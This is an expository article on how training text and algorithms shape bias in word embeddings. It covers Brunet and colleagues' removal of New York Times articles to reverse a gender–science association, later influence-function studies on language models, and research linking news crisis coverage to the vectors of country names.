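The measures also rank the files differently. Urban Dictionary is the least biased file for gender on three of the measures and the most biased on the fourth. The RND score for gender in the 4chan and 8chan file is 1.67, while none of the other four exceeds 0.21. RND uses straight-line distance, which grows with the length of the vectors, so this file may score higher only because its vectors are longer. Elsafoury and colleagues call the ranking inconclusive.

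The researchers also tested how well each file groups offensive words by category. The Google News vectors did best on words for crime and immoral behaviour, and the researchers suggest that crime reporting may be the reason. If they are right, the model learned the vocabulary of crime well from news, but that wouldn't mean that news ties crime to any particular group.

### An experiment that would separate text from algorithm

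The trouble with comparing ready-made files is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that news raises an effect size by 0.4 compared with tweets, and that GloVe raises it by 0.4 compared with skip-gram:

| | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Tweets | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Someone who compares news vectors from skip-gram with tweet vectors from GloVe gets 1.0 for both and wrongly concludes that the text makes no difference. Comparing news vectors from GloVe with tweet vectors from skip-gram gives a gap of 0.8, twice the true effect of the text. The error can be larger in real comparisons, since the effect of the algorithm on the racial-name tests was about 1.4 or more. Differences in corpus size, period, window and the treatment of capitals, phrases and hashtags can distort a comparison in the same way.

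Elsafoury and colleagues acknowledge that training the same model separately on each corpus would show the effect of the source directly, but they chose ready-made files because those are what people use. That is a good reason if the aim is to warn users about a particular file, but it doesn't help explain where a bias came from.

A matched experiment would fill in every cell of the table. It would use, say, a billion words each of news, encyclopedia articles, tweets and biomedical papers, from the same years where possible and cleaned by the same rules. It would run skip-gram, GloVe and a plain PMI count on each corpus, with the same window and vector length. All test words would have to be reasonably frequent and have the same main meaning in every corpus, which would have excluded "novel" from the PubMed tests.

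The experimenters would repeat each run with new random starting values and random samples of the documents to measure how much the results vary by chance. They would attribute a difference between news and tweets to the text if it had the same direction under all three methods and was clearly larger than this variation. They would also need neutral tests, such as flowers against insects, to detect whether a corpus weakens all associations. Lists of crisis words would be needed too, since none of these comparisons tested them. The experimenters would report each word's association alongside the WEAT effect size, because the effect size does not reflect a shift that all the words share.

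Even a clear result would not show which feature of news text was responsible, because newspapers differ from Twitter in their topics, authors, style, choice of stories and wording. Comparing news articles with encyclopedia entries about the same people would keep the choice of subject roughly equal and make differences in wording easier to see. Removing selected articles from one newspaper's archive and retraining is a stricter test, because the publisher, period and algorithm all stay the same.

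## Removing articles from a New York Times archive and retraining

Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe vectors on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from January 1987 to June 2007. They looked for the articles that made the vectors associate science with men and the arts with women, removed them, and retrained the vectors. Any shift larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from removing those articles.

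They define an article's differential bias as the effect size with the article in the corpus minus the effect size without it:

$$\Delta_p B=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

Here $p$ is the article, $w$ is the set of vectors trained on the whole corpus, $\tilde w$ is the set trained without $p$, and $B$ is the WEAT effect size. If the effect size is 1.14 with an article and 1.13 without it, the article's differential bias is 0.01, which means the article slightly strengthens the association. An article with a negative differential bias weakens the association. The definition also works for any other small part of the corpus, such as a paragraph or a set of articles.

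### Estimating an article's effect without retraining

Retraining the model 1.4 million times, leaving out a different article each time, would be impractical, so Brunet and colleagues used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a fitted model would change if a small part of its data changed. The estimate requires the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the fit worsens as the model's parameters move away from their best values. The *Times* model has about 86 million parameters, and a full table of curvatures would need a row and a column for each.

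They made the problem manageable by treating GloVe's context vectors and constant terms as fixed after training. Each word's vector then depends only on that word's own row of counts, so it can be updated separately, with a curvature table of just 200 rows and 200 columns. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train GloVe on the whole corpus.
2. Subtract one article's co-occurrence counts from the total.
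3. Update the vectors of the WEAT words that occur in the article, and leave all other vectors alone.
4. Recompute the effect size and subtract it from the original one.

The update in the third step is

$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\bigl[\nabla L(\tilde X_i,w)-\nabla L(X_i,w)\bigr]$$

where $X_i$ is the word's row of counts, $\tilde X_i$ is the same row without the article, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H_i$ is the word's curvature table. The bracket measures how strongly the changed counts pull on the vector, and the curvature determines how far it moves in response. The test for science and arts uses 32 words, so an article requires at most 32 updates.

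To illustrate the size of such a step, suppose that each vector is a single number, and that the context vectors of "his" and "her" are 1 and −1, with equal constant terms. Suppose also that "astronomy" occurs 200 times near "his" and 100 times near "her", enough for both counts to have full weight in GloVe. The best value for "astronomy" is then ½ log(200/100), or 0.35. If an astronomer's obituary supplies 20 of the pairs with "his", removing it lowers the best value to ½ log(180/100), or 0.29, which moves "astronomy" slightly away from the male end.

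The shortcut gives exactly 0.29 in this example because the context vectors stay fixed. In real retraining they change too, so Brunet and colleagues had to compare their estimates with results from models they had retrained.

### Checking the estimates

They used the *Times* archive and Simple English Wikipedia, a much smaller encyclopedia in basic English. They ran two WEAT tests on each corpus. One measured how science and arts words are associated with male and female words, and the other measured how words for musical instruments and weapons are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The last two rows of the table give the average effect sizes over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

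| | *New York Times* | Simple English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,412,846 | 29,344 |
| Length in words | 976 million | 17 million |
| Vocabulary | 213,687 | 44,806 |
| Numbers per vector | 200 | 75 |
| Science vs arts, male vs female | 1.14 (0.124) | 0.957 (0.150) |
| Instruments vs weapons, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.32 (0.056) | 0.108 (0.213) |

The ten runs differ only in their random starting values, but their results vary by far more than the effect of a typical article. Brunet and colleagues therefore removed articles in sets of 100 to 10,000 from the *Times* and 10 to 1,000 from Simple Wikipedia. Some sets contained the articles they estimated did most to strengthen an association, and others contained those they estimated did most to weaken it. They trained five new models for each set.

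The estimated and actual effect sizes agreed closely, with an r² between 0.986 and 0.997 in the four combinations of corpus and test. When a removal reversed an association, the estimates were too small, but they still ranked the sets correctly. The method is therefore reliable for finding influential articles but less exact for measuring large changes. The researchers could check only sets of articles, so the figure for any single article remains an estimate.

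Of the 40 chosen sets, 38 changed the effect size significantly when removed, and the two exceptions had only ten articles each. The researchers also removed 36 random sets, and only 2 made a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. Six of the random sets contained 10,000 articles each, so shrinking the archive by that much doesn't matter on its own.

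### How few articles reverse the result

Removing 1,000 chosen articles, or 0.07 per cent of the *Times* archive, reversed GloVe's association of science with men and the arts with women. Brunet and colleagues also trained word2vec on the reduced archives, using its CBOW method. The association's effect size in word2vec fell from 1.35 to 0.11 when they removed the 10,000 articles that had contributed most to it in GloVe, less than 1 per cent of the archive. The vectors did about as well as before on a standard analogy test. Removing the articles affected word2vec less than GloVe, but the researchers had chosen them without using word2vec, so the drop is good evidence that the text itself matters.

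The other 99.93 per cent of the *Times* archive also affects the association. Many articles push it up a little, and many push it down. Removing only articles that push it up can reverse the balance, while a random removal takes some of both. Similarly, if a candidate wins an election by 500 votes out of a million, removing 501 of the winner's votes reverses the result, although those votes are no different from the winner's other votes.

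A simpler way to find influential articles would be to subtract each article's counts from a table of positive PMI values (PMI with negative values set to zero) and measure WEAT in that table. Brunet and colleagues tried this on Simple Wikipedia. The next table shows how much the science and arts effect size fell when they retrained GloVe models without the articles each method had picked. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the association reversed.

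| Articles removed | Picked with PMI | Picked with influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 40% |
| 30 | 23% | 57% |
| 100 | 50% | 147% |
| 300 | 67% | 187% |

Associations measured with the PMI table broadly matched those measured with the GloVe vectors, with an r² of 0.725 over 2,000 random sets of words. But PMI was much worse at finding the few articles that influenced GloVe most.

### Obituaries, estrogen and women in astronomy

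Brunet and colleagues published the headlines of the 50 most influential *Times* articles for the science and arts test, 25 that strengthened the association and 25 that weakened it. The articles that strengthened it mostly described the work of male scientists and engineers. The obituary "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory" is first on that list, and a crime report, "Gunman in Iowa Wrote of Plans In Five Letters", is second. The list also includes several more obituaries of astronomers and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which lists prizewinners, nearly all of them men.

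The articles that weakened the association include interviews with female doctors and scientists, and four reports on estrogen or hormone therapy, which presumably put words for women close to the vocabulary of research. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" had the second-strongest weakening effect. It reports that women in astronomy get lower pay and less recognition than men, but it uses "women" and "astronomy" near each other many times. An article about discrimination against women can make the vectors look less biased because co-occurrence counts don't capture the meaning of a sentence.

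These obituaries are not obviously prejudiced, but even an accurate account of a man's career puts "he" and "his" near "astronomy". The choice of whom to commemorate probably mattered more than the wording, though the experiment can't show how far that choice was the editors' own. Most senior astronomers of Strand's generation were men, so a newspaper that covered every astronomer's death would still have printed mostly men's obituaries.

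Some of the most influential articles contained male or female words from the test's lists but only synonyms of its science or arts words. They affect the test result through shared neighbours, so a search for articles in which the test's words occur together would miss them.

### Rare words move most

"Astronomy" or "astronomer" appears in 13 of the 50 headlines, partly because "astronomy" is the rarest of the eight science words in the word list. "Hers" is the rarest of the female words, and it too occurs in many of the influential articles. Rarer words moved further when Brunet and colleagues removed the chosen sets of articles, and the logarithm of a word's frequency predicted how far it moved, with an r² of 0.828.

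In the invented example, removing the obituary's 20 pairs with "his" lowered the value of "astronomy" by 0.05. If "physics" were ten times as common, with 2,000 pairs with "his" and 1,000 with "her", removing 20 pairs with "his" would lower its value from 0.347 to 0.342, a tenth as much. WEAT still gives the two words equal weight, because each makes up an eighth of the average for science.

A few articles can therefore substantially change the test result by shifting the vectors of one or two rare words, even if the archive's general treatment of women and science hardly changes. Brunet and colleagues regard this as an exploitable weakness of WEAT. It also makes the reversal after the removal of 1,000 articles less dramatic than it sounds. However, the removals affected more than the rarest words. After removing 10,000 articles, the researchers projected all the science and arts words onto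 a male-to-female axis and saw a strong shift in the expected direction.

Choosing the word lists is another way to manipulate the test. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that when each target set has only one word, the effect size is always the maximum in one direction or the other.

Models trained on smaller archives are even more sensitive to which articles are included. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) trained models on random resamples of several collections, including 8,786 sports articles and 3,666 music articles from the *New York Times* of 2000. They drew documents with replacement, so each resample left out about 37 per cent of them and repeated others. With all four algorithms they tested, word similarities varied more when the documents changed than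 when only the random starting values did.

Antoniak and Mimno's clearest example comes from the opinions of a United States federal appeals court. They listed the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in seven of the resampled models, and no word appeared in all seven lists. One list suggests that the judges associated pregnancy with abortion, and another that they associated it with prison and family visits. They suggest that this variation comes partly from words that are rare overall but frequent in a few documents, such as a defendant's name, because leaving out one document can remove nearly every occurrence. They recommend averaging similarities over many resamples, especially for small corpora.

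Researchers can also estimate a margin of error for a word's vector. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) derived one for GloVe from how well the vector fits the record of how often the word appears near others. They found that the margin shrinks steadily as words become more frequent. Their formula works only for words with more distinct neighbours than the vector has numbers. For 300-number vectors, only 36 per cent of the vocabulary of the *Times* archive has enough neighbours. The other words have too little data for the method to estimate their uncertainty.

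### Is the weapons result a news effect?

The test on instruments and weapons gave 1.32 on the *Times* and 0.108 on Simple Wikipedia. This looks like the kind of difference that crisis reporting would produce. The unpleasant words include "murder", "death", "disaster", "kill" and "tragedy", and newspapers mention guns and bombs mostly when someone has used them. An encyclopedia can explain how a cannon works without mentioning deaths.

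However, in the study by Lauscher and Glavaš, full English Wikipedia scores about 1.5 on the same test, higher than the *Times* archive. If encyclopedic writing kept weapons away from unpleasant words, the full edition should have had a low score too. The two corpora in the experiment also differ in more than genre, since the *Times* archive has 57 times as many words and its vectors have 200 numbers instead of 75. Many words on the lists, such as "harpsichord", "bassoon" and "slingshot", are probably so rare in 17 million words of basic English that their vectors are mostly noise.

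*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) did not reproduce the low weapons-test score that Brunet and colleagues reported for Simple Wikipedia. McGovern trained GloVe on a Simple Wikipedia corpus with the same number of articles and words, using the same vector length and number of passes through the text. The weapons test gave an average of 1.04 over ten runs, compared with the earlier 0.108. That gap is more than four times the standard deviation that Brunet and colleagues measured between runs, so different starting values are unlikely to explain it. The score on the science and arts test fell from 0.957 to 0.577. An unreported difference in preparing the text or training the model may be responsible.

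Settings and algorithms also change the score on the full Wikipedia. Rai and Awekar (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained models with seven vector lengths, from 20 to 1,000 numbers. The weapons test score averaged 1.52 for word2vec, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across the lengths. For fastText it averaged 0.45, less than a third of what Lauscher and Glavaš found with the same algorithm.

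The low score on Simple Wikipedia therefore probably reflects corpus size and training settings more than the lack of news text. A fairer comparison would train 75-dimensional vectors on a 17-million-word subset of the *Times* archive.

### Pruning the corpus as a remedy

The experiment shows that an association can be reduced on a chosen test by deleting, before training, the few articles that contribute most to it. Deleting too many creates the opposite association, and a thousand can be enough to do so. It is unclear when to stop, because an effect size of zero may not match the makeup of the workforce or anyone's idea of fairness. The deletions would also remove accurate obituaries that record who did the science.

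Which articles to delete also depends on the test. On Simple Wikipedia, McGovern reduced the influence of articles that strengthened an association instead of deleting them. The effect size fell from 0.577 to 0.461 for science and arts and from 1.04 to 0.964 for weapons, with no loss of performance on analogies. But the adjustment has to be made separately for each set of WEAT words and updates only the vectors of those words, so it would do little for a search engine that uses thousands of others.

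Adding text is an alternative to deleting it. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this on small language models similar to BERT. They added a gender-swapped copy of every training sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59 per cent larger. The new model acquired clearly less bias and, with longer training, performed almost as well as before. When they instead duplicated the same number of random sentences, bias fell only a little, so most of the benefit came from the swapping rather than the extra text. In a news archive, however, this method would add invented people alongside real ones, such as a female version of Kaj Aage Strand.

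Trhlik and colleagues note that researchers rarely test such changes to the training text because retraining takes a lot of computing time. Their small models took just over 30 hours of graphics-processor time per experiment, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT model.

### Tracing language models to their training documents

Researchers have since tried to trace the outputs of language models to training documents in a similar way. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a 2025 paper on tracing harmful outputs, stereotypes and factual errors, lists removing the responsible data as one aim, but notes that existing methods struggle with the size of modern models. The theory is also less secure than for GloVe, where fitting a word vector with the context vectors fixed is a simple problem with a single best solution. A neural network's loss does not guarantee a single best solution. *Where's the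 Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that an influence score for a neural network describes how the trained model responds when a sentence gets more weight, and does not directly predict the result of retraining without that sentence.

Removal works well when a few documents contain a distinctive falsehood. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes models trained on planted errors, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The experimenters used influence scores to choose ten training examples to remove for each subject. After retraining, the models repeated the errors less often, and the reduction was larger than when simpler search methods chose the examples.

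Stereotypes are harder to trace because they can come from many ordinary sentences. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited documents instead of deleting them. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, then repeated the part of a language model's training that used them. They concluded from this and two similar experiments on factual knowledge that current ways of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases or abilities.

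Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions more directly, on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a given grammatical pattern or supported a given fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They then took examples that only the full model got right and checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten results contained the pattern. For pronouns like "himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, although a plain keyword search found the sentences containing them perfectly.

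Supporting sentences for facts were also difficult to find. The top ten results contained one at most 35 per cent of the time in one corpus and 26 per cent in Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, most of the influential sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the model's accuracy on these facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so it must have learned much of this information from less direct evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that someone who relies on influence scores could remove the wrong data. They trained each model with only one random seed, although influence scores are known to vary with the seed.

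## Crisis coverage in the news and the vectors of country names

Researchers removed articles and retrained the model, and so could show which obituaries and interviews shaped an association between science and men. The evidence on crisis language is less direct. Some researchers have measured how heavily newspapers cover violent and sudden events, and how they word that coverage. Others have trained vectors on news and tracked those of country names as wars began and ended. Few have done both with the same articles, so the link between the coverage and the vectors is often an inference.

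### Which deaths make the news

Death statistics provide an independent check on news outlets' choice of stories. In *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Our World in Data compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with how often the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website mentioned them. The comparison covered the 12 leading causes plus homicide, drug overdose and terrorism, which accounted for 76 per cent of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of these deaths but received 7 per cent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets divided their coverage among the causes in much the same way, despite their different politics.

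In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism the ratio was over 18,000, mainly because terrorism killed only 16 people in the country that year. If terrorism had killed 160 people and the coverage had stayed the same, the ratio would have been about 1,800. The homicide ratio is a more stable measure of how newspapers select stories because it is based on many more deaths.

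These figures describe the text, not any vectors. By the PMI argument, vectors trained on a newspaper full of murder stories will associate Chicago with murder only if murder takes up a larger share of the paper's coverage of Chicago than of its coverage of other places.

News coverage is also concentrated in time. For *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) collected 126,602 online articles published around six disasters and six violent attacks in the United States, from a week before each event to 30 days after it. Coverage peaked on the fifth day, at about 9 per cent of articles for attacks and 8 per cent for disasters, compared with 2.6 per cent a day if the articles had been spread evenly over the 38 days. It was back to its usual level after ten days.

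The study used a ready-made text-embedding model to give each article a vector, then followed the average vector from day to day. The average moved fastest four or five days after the event, and further for disasters than for attacks. The most prominent words also changed. On the day of an attack, they included "shooting", "victims" and "police". By the fifth day "firearm", "racism" and "extremism" had become prominent, by the tenth "hate crime", and by the thirtieth "legislation". In disaster coverage, the prominent words shifted from "evacuation" and "fatalities" towards "federal aid".

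Lugos and Gruppi used the vectors only to measure the coverage. They did not train the model on the articles, so the movement comes from changes in what journalists wrote. Training a model on such articles would probably affect the names of small places most. National newspapers rarely mention Uvalde, Texas, except in connection with the gunman's attack there in May 2022, so most of the name's neighbours would come from a few weeks of reporting.

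### How news words a crisis

Negative words in headlines can attract more clicks, which gives editors a reason to use them. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed experiments by Upworthy, a website known for click-bait. Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random. The main analysis covered 12,448 experiments, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These are relative changes, so a negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39 per cent to about 1.42 per cent.

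Because the story stayed the same within each experiment, the wording must have caused the difference. Positive words were still slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's headlines, at 2.83 per cent of all words against 2.62 per cent. A site can therefore use more positive words than negative ones even when its readers prefer negative wording. Upworthy also specialised in viral stories, so its mix of words is weak evidence about newspapers.

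The longest newspaper record comes from *The Times* of London, where Stefan Geiß, Christina Viehmann and Conor Kelly traced crisis coverage from 1785 to 2020. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Increase in media coverage of crises* (2024), they identified more than 1,000 crisis events that led to major waves of news, about four a year. Such events became somewhat more frequent and more clustered over time, but crisis rhetoric grew much more strongly. The researchers give three main reasons: interest groups have become more numerous and better at presenting their causes as crises, governments now spend money in many more areas of life, and newspapers no longer depend on political parties and have to earn their own income.

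The researchers found the events through the waves of news they caused, so the comparison is between two kinds of coverage and can't show whether life became more or less dangerous. It does suggest that the word "crisis" now appears among different words. If newspapers apply it to schools, hospitals and pensions as well as to wars and epidemics, its vector should move towards those subjects. Its association with war could weaken even while the word becomes more common. These predictions are based on how training works, and the researchers did not train vectors to test them.

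Feliciani, Corbetta and colleagues (2023), in *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media*, examined 372 reports from 26 news sources on 188 accidents between 1900 and 2019. "Stampede" was consistently one of the most frequent words, usually alongside "people". Dictionaries define a stampede as a sudden rush, often of frightened animals. But in many deadly crowd accidents, people are packed too tightly to rush anywhere, and they fall and suffocate under one another. Researchers also agree that panic is rare in these accidents and that people often help each other.

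"Panic" was much less prominent than "stampede" in press reports, but scientific publications on crowd dynamics used it regularly. Feliciani and colleagues connect its spread there with an influential paper from 2000. The researchers counted words without checking what each author meant, so their count may include papers that use "panic" only to criticise the term. Even so, a model trained on research papers could associate crowds with panic more strongly than one trained on newspapers.

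Wikipedia differs from both because its editors can replace a misleading word in an old description, whereas a newspaper archive normally keeps the words of the first report. Feliciani and colleagues compared 68 Wikipedia pages on crowd accidents as they stood two weeks before the disaster in Itaewon, Seoul, which killed 159 people in October 2022, with the same pages seven months later. Editors had changed "stampede" to "crush" in ten places and to "surge" in three. Thirteen changes in more than 65,000 words would hardly move a vector, and the researchers can't confirm that Itaewon prompted them.

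The researchers also used a language model to label the emotions in each report. The fear score of headlines rose from about 0.5 in reports from 1900–1979 to nearly 0.8 in the most recent ones, while the score of the article bodies changed little. If the labels are right, a corpus of headlines would give crowd accidents a more frightening context than a corpus of full articles from the same newspapers.

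Automatic emotion and sentiment scores can mislead, however, because describing some events requires negative words. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports that in coverage of the war in Ukraine after the Bucha massacre, Russian media scored as deeply negative towards Russia, although one would expect state-aligned outlets to support it. The paper attributes this to sentiment models treating words for violence, casualties and destruction as negative whatever the political framing.

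### Selection and wording in French headlines

*Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026) measures the subject of a story and its wording separately, because a single sentiment score mixes the two. The audit covers 902,111 headlines about politics, the economy and society from 25 French outlets, published between 2022 and 2025.

To measure wording, Sobhy looked for four devices: loaded vocabulary, blame, language that presents something as a threat, and headlines phrased as questions. For example, "Les migrants envahissent" ("Migrants are invading") presents migrants as a threat, while "Des migrants arrivent" ("Migrants are arriving") doesn't. To measure selection, he sorted the headlines into ten kinds of story and marked the "high-charge" ones, such as stories of crime, conflict, scandal and crisis. Three language models labelled 10,000 headlines, and Sobhy used the labels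 to train classifiers for the rest.

At least one wording device appeared in 34.6 per cent of the headlines, and 31.3 per cent were high-charge. The rates varied widely by outlet. Fdesouche, a far-right news aggregator, used a device in 72.6 per cent of its headlines, and 82.1 per cent were high-charge. For the regional newspaper *Ouest-France*, the figures were 7.2 and 4.6 per cent.

Outlets with an unusual choice of stories tended to have unusual wording too. The correlation between the two was 0.74, so each accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the other. With only 25 outlets, the correlation is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.50 to 0.94. Individual outlets are better evidence that one can be unusual without the other. The weekly *JDD* had a distinctive choice of stories and ordinary wording, while the broadcaster TF1's news site had the reverse.

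Sobhy also looked at headlines that named particular groups. The "expected" column in the next table gives the share of a group's headlines that would contain a wording device if they were worded like other headlines from the same year about the same kind of story.

| Group named | Headlines | With a wording device | Expected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 4,646 | 78.7% | 49.6% | +29.1 |
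| Muslims | 4,720 | 66.4% | 46.6% | +19.8 |
| Migrants | 9,606 | 58.4% | 40.7% | +17.7 |
| Police | 14,313 | 57.6% | 46.5% | +11.1 |
| Workers | 15,456 | 39.8% | 52.8% | −13.0 |

The differences don't measure hostility. Much of the coverage that named Jews was about antisemitism or about security in Israel and Gaza, and a headline condemning an antisemitic attack can easily contain a word for threat or blame. The story categories are also broad, with "crime" covering both a burglary and a massacre. Sobhy did not train a model on these headlines, but in the training text of such a model, the names of some groups would still appear near alarming words more often than the names of others, whether the writers meant to attack those groups or defend them.

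The share of headlines with a wording device rose from 31.7 per cent in 2022 to 38.1 per cent in 2025. Changes in the mix of stories account for only 1.2 percentage points of the increase, and stronger wording within the same kinds of story for about 4.9. The calculation controls for the category of an event but not its intensity, so it cannot rule out that the events within each kind became graver.

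The percentages are probably too high. When two people independently re-labelled 499 of the headlines, they confirmed only 42 per cent of the language models' threat labels and 64 per cent of the labels for loaded vocabulary. Comparisons between outlets or years are more trustworthy, since the same classifiers scored them all. The audit also can't detect stories that every outlet ignored.

### Detecting wars from the names of countries

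Researchers can check vectors against records of armed conflict, much as they can check news coverage against death statistics. In *Tracing armed conflicts with diachronic word embedding models*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2017) asked whether changes in the words around a country's name in each year's news could be used to detect that a war had started or ended there. They used text from 1994 to 2010 in Gigaword, a large archive of English news.

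Their best method had four steps:

1. Train a separate word2vec model on each year's news, using the CBOW method.
2. Choose words closely related to armed conflict. They started with "kill", "die", "injury", "dead", "death", "wound" and "massacre", and added the nearest neighbours of each, for a total of 26.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary by its closeness to a country's name, and note the position of each of the 26 words on a scale from 0 (farthest) to 1 (closest).
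4. Subtract the previous year's positions from the current ones, and give the 26 differences to a classifier.

If "massacre" stood at 0.70 in the ranking for Norland one year and at 0.95 the next, for example, the classifier's input for that word would be the difference, 0.25. The classifier used such differences to predict whether conflict in the country had escalated, calmed down or stayed the same.

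The correct answers came from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records conflicts that involve at least one government and cause at least 25 battle deaths. Each country scored 0 for a year without conflict, 1 for a conflict with 25 to 999 deaths, and 2 for one with 1,000 or more. A rise or fall of at least half a point counted as a change. The test had 832 cases, from 52 countries and other locations over 16 years. Conflict escalated in 10 per cent of cases and calmed down in 11 per cent.

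For each type of answer in the table, precision is the share of the classifier's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the real cases it found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The last column gives the F1 of guessing at random in proportion to the actual frequency of the three answers.

| Change in conflict | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
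| Escalated | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Calmed down | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| No change | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Average | | | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The researchers compared their average of 0.36 with an earlier method, Procrustes alignment, which rotates one year's vectors to match another's and measures how far a word has moved. Procrustes scored between 0.15 and 0.29, depending on how they trained the models, which makes it a weak baseline because random guessing averages 0.32. The clearer result is that the new method was more than twice as good as guessing at finding escalations. It was still poor in practice, because it would have found about 27 of roughly 83 escalations and raised more than 130 false alarms.

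The start of a war therefore changes the vector of a country's name, but only faintly from one year to the next. Two things could obscure the change: training each model from new random values slightly alters every word's neighbours, and words such as "dead" and "injury" also appear in reports of earthquakes and plane crashes. The test also measures only changes. A country in the middle of a long war counts as "no change", even if its name stays close to "massacre" throughout, so these scores don't show how strongly vectors associate countries with war in general.

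Other crisis words, such as "threat", would have made the test even harder. In *How Does the Language of 'Threat' Vary Across News Domains?*, Ryazanov and Björklund sorted British news articles from the summer of 2022 by topic and trained a separate word2vec model on each topic. In war reports, the words closest to "threat" included "geopolitical", "escalation" and "strategic". In sports reports, they included "creativity", "backline" and "pressing". The sports group had 13,594 articles and the war group had 4,018. A single model trained on all of them would give "threat" one vector for both uses, so reports of a country playing well in a football tournament could move that country's vector closer to "threat".

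The conflict record also depends partly on the news. The program's staff find many conflicts by reading news reports, and Kutuzov and colleagues took their seven starting words from the search terms used to filter those reports. A war that the news agencies ignored could therefore be missing from both the vectors and the list of correct answers.

### From countries to armed groups

The same researchers, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid, got stronger results in *Temporal dynamics of semantic relations in word embeddings* (2017), where they tried to identify the armed groups active in a country from the vector of its name. They took pairs such as Uganda and the Lord's Resistance Army and calculated the transformation that best mapped the country vectors to the group vectors. They then applied it to country vectors from the following year and checked which words were closest to the result.

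The right group came first in 37.3 per cent of cases and was among the ten closest words in 62.6 per cent. For these results, the researchers took the model from one year and continued training it on the next year's news, so the word vectors largely kept their positions. When they trained a new model for each year instead, the right group was among the ten closest words only 1.8 per cent of the time. New models arrange the same relations along different directions, so a transformation learned in one does not work in another. New models had worked best in the escalation test because that method compared rankings within each model and did not apply a direction learned in one year to the next.

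Many of the correct answers were conflicts that had continued from the previous year. In a trial on 2001, 31 of the 38 country-group pairs were already in the earlier data. For the seven new pairs, the right group ranked first only once and in the top ten three times. One success was the Kosovo Liberation Army's insurgency in Macedonia, a country that did not appear in the training pairs.

An earlier part of the study indicates how much of a country's vector concerns its wars. Using one model trained on the whole archive, the researchers searched for a country by the name of an armed group and found the right one among the top ten words in 70.8 per cent of cases. When they searched for the group by the name of the country, they succeeded in at most 35.0 per cent. One reason is that several groups may fight in the same country. Another is probably that newspapers mention an insurgent group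 almost only in connection with its war, while they also mention India for its elections, films and cricket.

These tests included only countries with a conflict, which makes the task easier. *One-to-X analogical reasoning on word embeddings* (Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid, 2019) added peaceful countries, for which the right answer was no group, and a second corpus, made up of online news from 20 English-speaking countries between 2010 and 2017. A baseline that always named two groups scored an F1 of 0.28 on Gigaword and 0.34 on the newer corpus. Rejecting candidates that lay too far from the predicted vector raised both scores to 0.41. The improved method still missed more than half of the real groups, and more than half of the groups it named were wrong.

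Researchers have since moved to contextual methods. Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, combined newswire-based embeddings of governments, militias and other armed actors with records of past violence, and forecast escalation better than traditional models did. Forecast accuracy doesn't measure how news coverage has shaped the vector of a country's name. A model can forecast well because the reports contain early signs of fighting, whether or not it represents the country fairly.

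### Does coverage or conflict tie a country to war?

If newspapers report on a country mainly during its wars, a model trained on those reports should associate the country's name with war. This follows from how training works, and it fits the results on armed groups. But those studies compared vectors with actual wars. They didn't compare countries with equally severe wars but different amounts of peacetime coverage, so they can't separate the effect of selective coverage from the effect of the conflict itself.

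A suitable test would compare pairs of countries with similar numbers of battle deaths, where newspapers covered one for many reasons and the other almost only for its fighting. If newspapers' selection of stories matters, the second country's name should be closer to the conflict words. Researchers could then add ordinary articles about that country to the corpus and retrain to see whether the association weakens. Comparing news sources from different places would also help. Kutuzov and colleagues suggested training on the *New York Times* and on China's Xinhua news agency to see how the source changes the results.

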